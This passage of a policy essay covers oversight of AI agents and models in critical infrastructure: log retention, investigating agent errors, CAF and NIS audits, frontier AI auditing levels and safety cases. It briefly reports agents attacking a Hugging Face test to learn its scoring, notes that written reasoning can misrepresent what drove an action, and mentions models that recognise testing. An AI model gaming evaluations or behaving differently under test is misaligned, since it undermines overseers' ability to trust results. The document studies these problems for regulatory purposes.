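The logs are cheap enough to store. If the agent handles 500 tasks a day, each with 100 steps and about 80 kilobytes of text per step, it produces 4 gigabytes of logs a day, or roughly 1.5 terabytes a year. Securing them is harder. They contain customers' details and a good description of the network's weak points, so the company has to protect them as carefully as anything else it owns.

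A company also has to keep its logs long enough to investigate an incident discovered late. Anthropic found its breaches about three months after the first one, and a similar time passed between the Medicare access and its disclosure. A company that deleted logs after 30 days would have had none left to examine. The EU AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, and signatories to the code of practice must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

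Containing an incident can destroy evidence of its cause, because an operator's first instinct is to switch the agent off, rewrite its instructions and retrain whatever went wrong. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. The water company can easily follow a rule like that by saving a copy of every version, since its 5,000 weights fit into 20 kilobytes. The network company never had the weights, so it depends on the developer to keep the old version running.

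Narayan wants government to "establish quickly what has gone wrong" when an agent causes a serious incident. Officials can't do that from the operator's logs alone if the missing records are on a server in California. This is the best argument for applying the clause abroad to some extent.

### What stays unexplained

With ordinary software, the investigator finds the faulty line, shows that it produces the error, and shows that correcting it removes the error. With the repair-list agent, she starts by giving the model the same input again, but it may well get the answer right, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If it makes this mistake once in 500 runs, she needs about 1,500 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again.

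She can then vary the input. Suppose a manager had added an instruction in October to keep the repair list short, and she suspects that it made the agent more likely to see duplicates. She reruns the storm night many times, with and without the instruction. If the true error rates are 2 per cent with it and 1 per cent without it, she needs about 2,300 runs of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The company can afford that many runs, and it can delete the instruction if they show that it raises the error rate.

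The experiment shows that the instruction doubles the error rate, but not why it does so, why the error still happens without the instruction, or which other harmless-looking instructions would have the same effect. Ordinary software has some of these problems too, when a fault appears only under unusual timing, but the engineer can keep reading the code until she finds the cause.

The attack on Hugging Face left investigators with an unusually rich record. METR examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning in August and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Investigators can count messages and the agents that sent them, but they have to infer a motive from what the agents wrote, and a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of what produced its actions.

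This makes the required reporting difficult. The final report under NIS2 must give the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident, and under the CAF's principle on lessons learned, an organisation should understand why its incidents happened. Writing that "the model sometimes does this" would be true but inadequate. The network company could more usefully report which conditions raise the error rate, and that it has withdrawn the agent's permission to close reports.

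The dosing model is easier to investigate, because the company has the weights and the same readings always produce the same dose. Engineers can reproduce the request for 0.8 mg/L exactly, then raise the cloudiness reading a little at a time and see how the requested dose changes. They might suspect that the training records contained too few storms of this kind, in which case they could add some, retrain the model and check whether the requested dose rises to 1.2 mg/L. If it does, that supports their explanation, though they would have to test the retrained model in all other conditions before using it at the works.

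## Who checks the claims

An operator is the first to report almost everything described so far, including its grades, test results and explanation of an accident. An auditor and the regulator then have to decide whether to believe the operator.

### From a self-assessment to a fine

Suppose the water company is running its dosing model and rates itself "achieved" for secure configuration (B4.b) in its yearly CAF return. Its evidence includes a statement that nobody who can retrain the model can also edit the controller's dose limits. That was true in the spring, but in July a data scientist who can retrain the model received access to the limits file while covering for a sick colleague, and kept it afterwards.

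The manager who fills in the return will probably check the access policy, which is fine, and miss the problem in the list of accounts. An outsider might ask for the list. The NCSC lets the organisation, its regulator or a qualified firm acting for the regulator carry out a CAF assessment, and it now vets such firms through its Cyber Resilience Audit scheme. Catherine H announced in *Cyber Resilience Audit (CRA) scheme launches for assured CAF-based audits* that organisations could buy audits from a growing list of firms. UKAuthority's *NCSC launches cyber resilience audit scheme* names the Department of Health and Social Care, NHS England and Northern Ireland's Department of Finance as early adopters among the bodies that oversee a sector.

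The NCSC's *Cyber Resilience Audit Scheme Standard* (2024) sets the entry requirements. Each firm needs a head consultant with a chartered title in cyber security audit and assurance, who is responsible for the quality of its reports but doesn't have to check every one. Each audit needs a team leader with at least the principal title. Everyone involved must have read and understood the latest CAF. The standard doesn't require knowledge of machine learning, although the head consultant must work out which skills each audit needs.

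The customer in this scheme is the organisation that contracts for the audit, which will often be the operator. The NCSC also expects firms to seek feedback as evidence that customers are satisfied. That is normal in consultancy, but a water company that has just lost a grade may be dissatisfied with the firm that audited it. A sector's oversight body can reduce the problem by setting its own requirements, which the team leader must then follow.

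The auditor finds the data scientist's account and lowers the grade. The company writes an improvement plan, promising to remove the access by October. If it misses that deadline, the Drinking Water Inspectorate can issue an enforcement notice setting out what the company must fix and by when. Since the end of 2020, a regulator has also been able to begin the process of fining a company without first issuing an enforcement notice, but it must give the company a chance to respond. The company can appeal to a tribunal.

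A regulator can currently fine an operator up to £17 million. The Bill, as introduced, changes the maximum for the most serious breaches to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This raises the maximum only for operators with a turnover above £425 million, so many water companies would see no difference. A frontier developer with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined up to £800 million.

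### What two reviews found

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which used to run the policy, surveyed operators, digital providers and regulators twice. It published the results in its *Post-Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2020) and *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2022).

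| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators that replied | 117 | 68 |
| Response rate, including digital providers | 23% | 14% |
| Operators reporting that senior managers gave security more priority | 60% | 69% |
| CAF users who found it very or extremely useful | 56% | 46% |
| Operators satisfied with their regulator's guidance and support | 60% | 68% |
| Operators who said the enforcement regime had not led them to improve | 57% | 49% |
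| Operators who thought the enforcement regime proportionate | 81% | 72% |
| Penalty notices issued so far | 0 | 0 |

Most operators that replied said they were doing more about security, and many credited the Regulations. Most regulators thought security would keep improving without the Regulations, but more slowly. These are decent results for a young regime, though they come from volunteers describing their own progress. The changes between the two surveys mean little. For instance, 99 operators answered the enforcement question the first time and 65 the second, so a fall from 57 to 49 per cent could easily be chance.

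Enforcement had barely begun by the 2022 review. DCMS could confirm enforcement by only two of the 12 regulators, and the regulators' evidence suggested that some cases had merited action but received none. An operator could have used the first four years to estimate its chance of a fine. About 600 organisations had gone nearly four years without a penalty, or roughly 2,350 organisation-years, so by the 3/*n* rule the yearly chance was probably below 1 in 780. Even at the £17 million maximum, the expected cost would have been under £22,000 a year, less than the salary of one security engineer.

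Regulators had practical reasons to avoid enforcement. DCMS noted in 2020 that regulators could charge operators for most supervision but not for enforcement, so they had to fund cases from elsewhere. Some thought the legal grounds for action were unclear. They also valued their relationships with operators, and DCMS found signs that the fear of fines discouraged companies from reporting incidents. The Bill would let regulators recover enforcement costs, which would remove the funding problem but not the other reasons.

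A regime with no fines can still work if companies fix what regulators point out. DCMS cited the number of operators with improvement plans as evidence that they do, but gave that number as 61 in one place and 67 in another. It had no good measure of the result and could not say whether the Regulations had reduced the number of successful attacks. Operators and digital providers reported 13 incidents in 2019 and 12 in 2020, when the government had originally expected 1,348 a year, and DCMS concluded that the definition of an incident was missing important ones. It hoped to start collecting a set of figures annually, including the number of independent CAF audits.

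The estimate of value for money is weak too. DCMS argued that the Regulations would pay for themselves by preventing less than one attack a year on the scale of WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware that disrupted the health service at an estimated cost of £92 million. That holds for the £57.9 million a year that the Regulations cost business directly. But the review's average yearly costs for all organisations and regulators total about £107 million, so the Regulations would have to prevent about 1.2 such attacks a year to cover them, though DCMS thought £92 million was probably too low. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises the evidence behind British regulation, rated the review fit for purpose in its *Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2022), but that rating doesn't settle whether the Regulations work.

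### What an expert adds

Ten of the 12 regulators used the CAF in 2022, while the health department and the Scottish Government had alternatives. Regulators also assessed their sectors at different intervals, which made sectors hard to compare and created difficulties for companies that work in several. DCMS found that five regulators lacked the tools they needed. Their complaints included limited legal powers, too few staff with the skills to apply the CAF, and trouble recruiting and keeping security specialists.

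These shortages do more damage under an outcome-based duty than under a prescriptive one, because the assessor has to recognise a bad argument rather than count days. Let *q* be the share of "achieved" claims that are true, and *d* the share of false ones that an assessor catches. If she passes all the true claims, the chance that a claim she has passed is true is

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-d)}$$

Suppose 60 per cent of claims are true. An expert who catches 80 per cent of the false ones raises confidence in a passed claim to 88 per cent. A newcomer who catches 20 per cent raises it to only 65 per cent, which is hardly worth paying for. Both issue the same certificate, so an outsider who sees only the certificate can't tell which of them signed it.

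Learned components will probably lower *d* for a while, even for good assessors. An auditor with 20 years' experience of pumping stations will notice a shared password, but she may accept a claim that the model was 99.9 per cent accurate in testing without asking how many of the tests took place in storms.

A single cyber regulator could bring together the few people who would question test results. This was one attraction of the Office for Cyber Resilience that Lord Birt proposed and the government rejected. Most EU countries chose a single authority under the original directive. DCMS thought a single authority could give clearer, more focused advice, but that separate regulators knew their own sectors better. To question the dosing model's test results, an assessor needs to know some statistics, but she also needs to know that silt can foul a chlorine analyser, and a central office might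 have nobody who knows that.

The AI Security Institute could supply the missing AI expertise while leaving decisions to existing inspectors, such as those for water. It could write indicators of good practice for learned components, as the NCSC did for the CAF. It could also train assessors and lend them staff for difficult cases.

Lord Tarassenko's amendments on statutory powers for the institute raise the question of whether developers should have to give it access to unreleased models, which they now do voluntarily. Developers might share less if the institute's findings could lead to a fine. But while access is voluntary they can also withdraw it, most likely when the findings are bad. A reasonable compromise would be to let the institute demand access and leave penalties to a regulator, although developers' lawyers would still treat every conversation with the institute as possible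 evidence.

### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) argues that regulation of frontier AI should start mostly with high-level principles and become more specific as practice matures. Nobody yet knows which safety measures work best, and the technology changes quickly. A detailed rule written too early could force companies to do something useless, or let them comply with its wording without serving its purpose. A principle such as "keep model weights secure against capable attackers" would still apply after several generations of technology. As conditions for this approach, the paper says that regulators must closely oversee how developers interpret the principles and that governments must urgently build up regulators' expertise.

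The second condition is the difficult one. The NIS Regulations began in much the same way, and four years later five of the 12 regulators still lacked the right tools. If a regulator can't judge what a principle requires, the developer decides. By the time the regulator is ready to write rules, the industry's habits may have become the accepted standard.

As noted earlier, Stelling and colleagues gave low overall scores to the safety frameworks that 12 companies wrote for themselves. They found independent oversight especially weak. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a way to measure severity. Several judge their risk relative to competitors, which would let the whole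 industry lower its standards together without any company breaking its commitments.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. Stelling and colleagues scored only whether a commitment was present, not its quality, and admit that scoring involves judgement. They conclude that the frameworks currently work better for a company's own risk management than for letting outsiders hold it to account, which is a problem for any regulator that plans to enforce them.

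Operators' requests suggest that neither more nor less specific requirements would please everybody. Of the 39 operators that told DCMS how to improve the CAF, 23 per cent wanted it to be less specific and more nuanced, while others wanted more specific requirements.

A regulator can use specific rules for some practices and broader principles for others. Engineers already know how to keep logs that an agent can't edit, require two people to approve a copy of the weights, and notify customers before a model changes, so rules could cover these now. Nobody has settled how much testing for sabotage or hidden behaviour is enough, so principles make more sense there. It would also help to set a deadline for the regulator to either write a rule for this testing or explain publicly why it still can't, because the rule could otherwise be postponed indefinitely.

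### Auditing a frontier developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. It reports that most outside assessments now rely on public information and products. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the assessment's timing, its scope and what the assessor publishes.

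They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that a reader can tell how much an audit proves:

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best of current practice; proposed as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
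| AAL-3 | The same with fewer assumptions, across all the relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

Auditors get more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This can include access to a model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few auditors might read certain documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system, which would itself need checking, might summarise material too sensitive for any outsider to see.

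Apollo Research's three days of testing GPT-6 Astra seem closest to AAL-1. The testers learned something about one model and rightly declined to draw strong conclusions. An AAL-1 audit would also have missed the engineer who took a bribe and sent out a model's weights, because the system that customers used was working as intended. At AAL-2 the auditor would look at the whole company, and might ask who can copy files from the research cluster and whether anyone reviews that list. The auditor might still miss the engineer, but would at least be examining the access needed to copy the weights.

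Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. If a developer releases a model every 57 days, some findings would lapse almost as soon as the auditor signed them. They therefore propose occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, combined with new checks after major releases or incidents and automatic monitoring of the live service.

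Payment is a problem here, as in the British scheme, because auditors have a reason to be lenient if a client can hire someone more lenient the next year. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and research into other ways of paying auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems or might sell audits, so they have an interest in a larger market. That doesn't weaken the argument that companies shouldn't audit themselves, but it is a reason for some caution about the recommendation to expand the industry quickly.

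Legislators are taking up outside audits in Illinois' SB 315 and California's auditor laws of 2026. SB 53, California's earlier law, requires a developer to describe in its framework how it uses outside assessors, but not to hire any. Signatories to the EU's code of practice generally must use independent evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when no qualified evaluator is available. An audit clause is more useful if someone other than the developer approves the auditor, the auditor can see confidential records, the report goes to a regulator, and a bad report has consequences.

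The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It could still do some good, since a company that has hired an auditor will find it embarrassing to dismiss one. However, the company may accept that embarrassment if a serious finding would delay a profitable model by six months.

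### A safety case for the dosing model

Unlike a CAF grade, a safety case shows how the conclusion was reached from the evidence. The company has to state a claim about the system, explain why it is true, and attach evidence to each step of the argument. A good safety case also lists the doubts that could defeat a step, which specialists call defeaters.

Suppose the water company claims that errors by its model will send badly treated water to customers less than once in 100 years. The case might break down like this:

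| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers never receive far too much chlorine | The controller caps every dose at 1.8 mg/L | Tests of every combination of request and last dose | Somebody could edit the cap |
| The model asks for far too little less than once a year | It rarely fails on familiar inputs, and few inputs are unfamiliar | 30,000 simulated situations without a failure; records of past conditions | The simulation may have the chemistry wrong |
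| The outlet closes in time at least 99 times in 100 | Detection takes at most 15 minutes, and the water stays in the tank for 30 | 300 trials without a failure | Silt could foul the analyser |
| The case still describes the works | Staff recheck it whenever the model, a sensor or a limit changes | Change records | Somebody could make a change without recording it |

The second and third claims together give the earlier figure of at most one release of badly treated water in 125 years, so the company has met its target by a small margin.

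Now the assessor turns to the doubt about silt. Suppose half of the model's bad doses happen in storms, and that in a storm the analyser fails one time in ten. The average chance that it misses a bad dose is then

$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.055$$

and multiplying by the earlier limit of 0.8 episodes of under-dosing a year gives 0.044, or about once in 23 years. The claim fails, even though every piece of evidence in the table is accurate. The 300 trials took place in clean water.

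CAF grading could easily miss this, because an assessor might give the company full marks for monitoring, testing and maintenance, each on its own evidence, without asking whether the model and the analyser fail in the same weather. The safety case shows the two numbers being multiplied, which makes it easier for someone to object. It also points to a fairly cheap remedy, which is to switch to the old dosing rule whenever the water is very cloudy. The model would then cause no bad doses in storms, and its remaining errors would reach customers about once in 250 years. The old rule can make mistakes in storms too, but the works carried that risk before it had a model.

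The first row also covers the data scientist's forgotten access. Once the company has listed "somebody could edit the cap" as a doubt, a current list of accounts is the natural evidence against it, and a copy of the access policy looks inadequate.

All this depends on the company writing down the right doubts, which it has little incentive to look for. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is and explain away the rest, which is confirmation bias. A reviewer who starts from the finished argument can do the same. Leveson thought engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe.

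The best-known failure concerns a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, another company, QinetiQ, had advised on it, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. The work had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after more than 30 years of flying. BAE Systems had also left open about 40 per cent of the hazards it identified, and the ministry had not realised this.

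On paper, the Nimrod had everything a regulator might ask for, including a structured argument, an independent adviser and a formal acceptance. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be short, written by people who knew the aircraft, and renamed "risk cases" so that nobody began by assuming the aircraft was safe.

The CAF's rule against treating a lack of past trouble as proof of security is a partial defence. A regulator could add another by asking an engineer from one of the other treatment works to spend two days on site and, before reading the company's case, write the strongest argument she can that the dosing system is unsafe. If she lists silt, ammonia and a badly calibrated pump, and the company lists only silt, the assessor learns of two more possible problems and that the company either missed them or left them out.

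Doubts about a frontier model are harder to resolve. Stelling and colleagues list three usual arguments in such cases: the model can't do the dangerous thing, safeguards would stop it if it tried, or it is unlikely to try. The dosing case relies almost entirely on the second argument, which is why it fits into four rows. The first and third rest largely on tests, and both can weaken if the model recognises that it is being tested. A developer could still write a persuasive 300-page case for its next release, and the regulator would need someone who could find the one flawed step in it before the following release.
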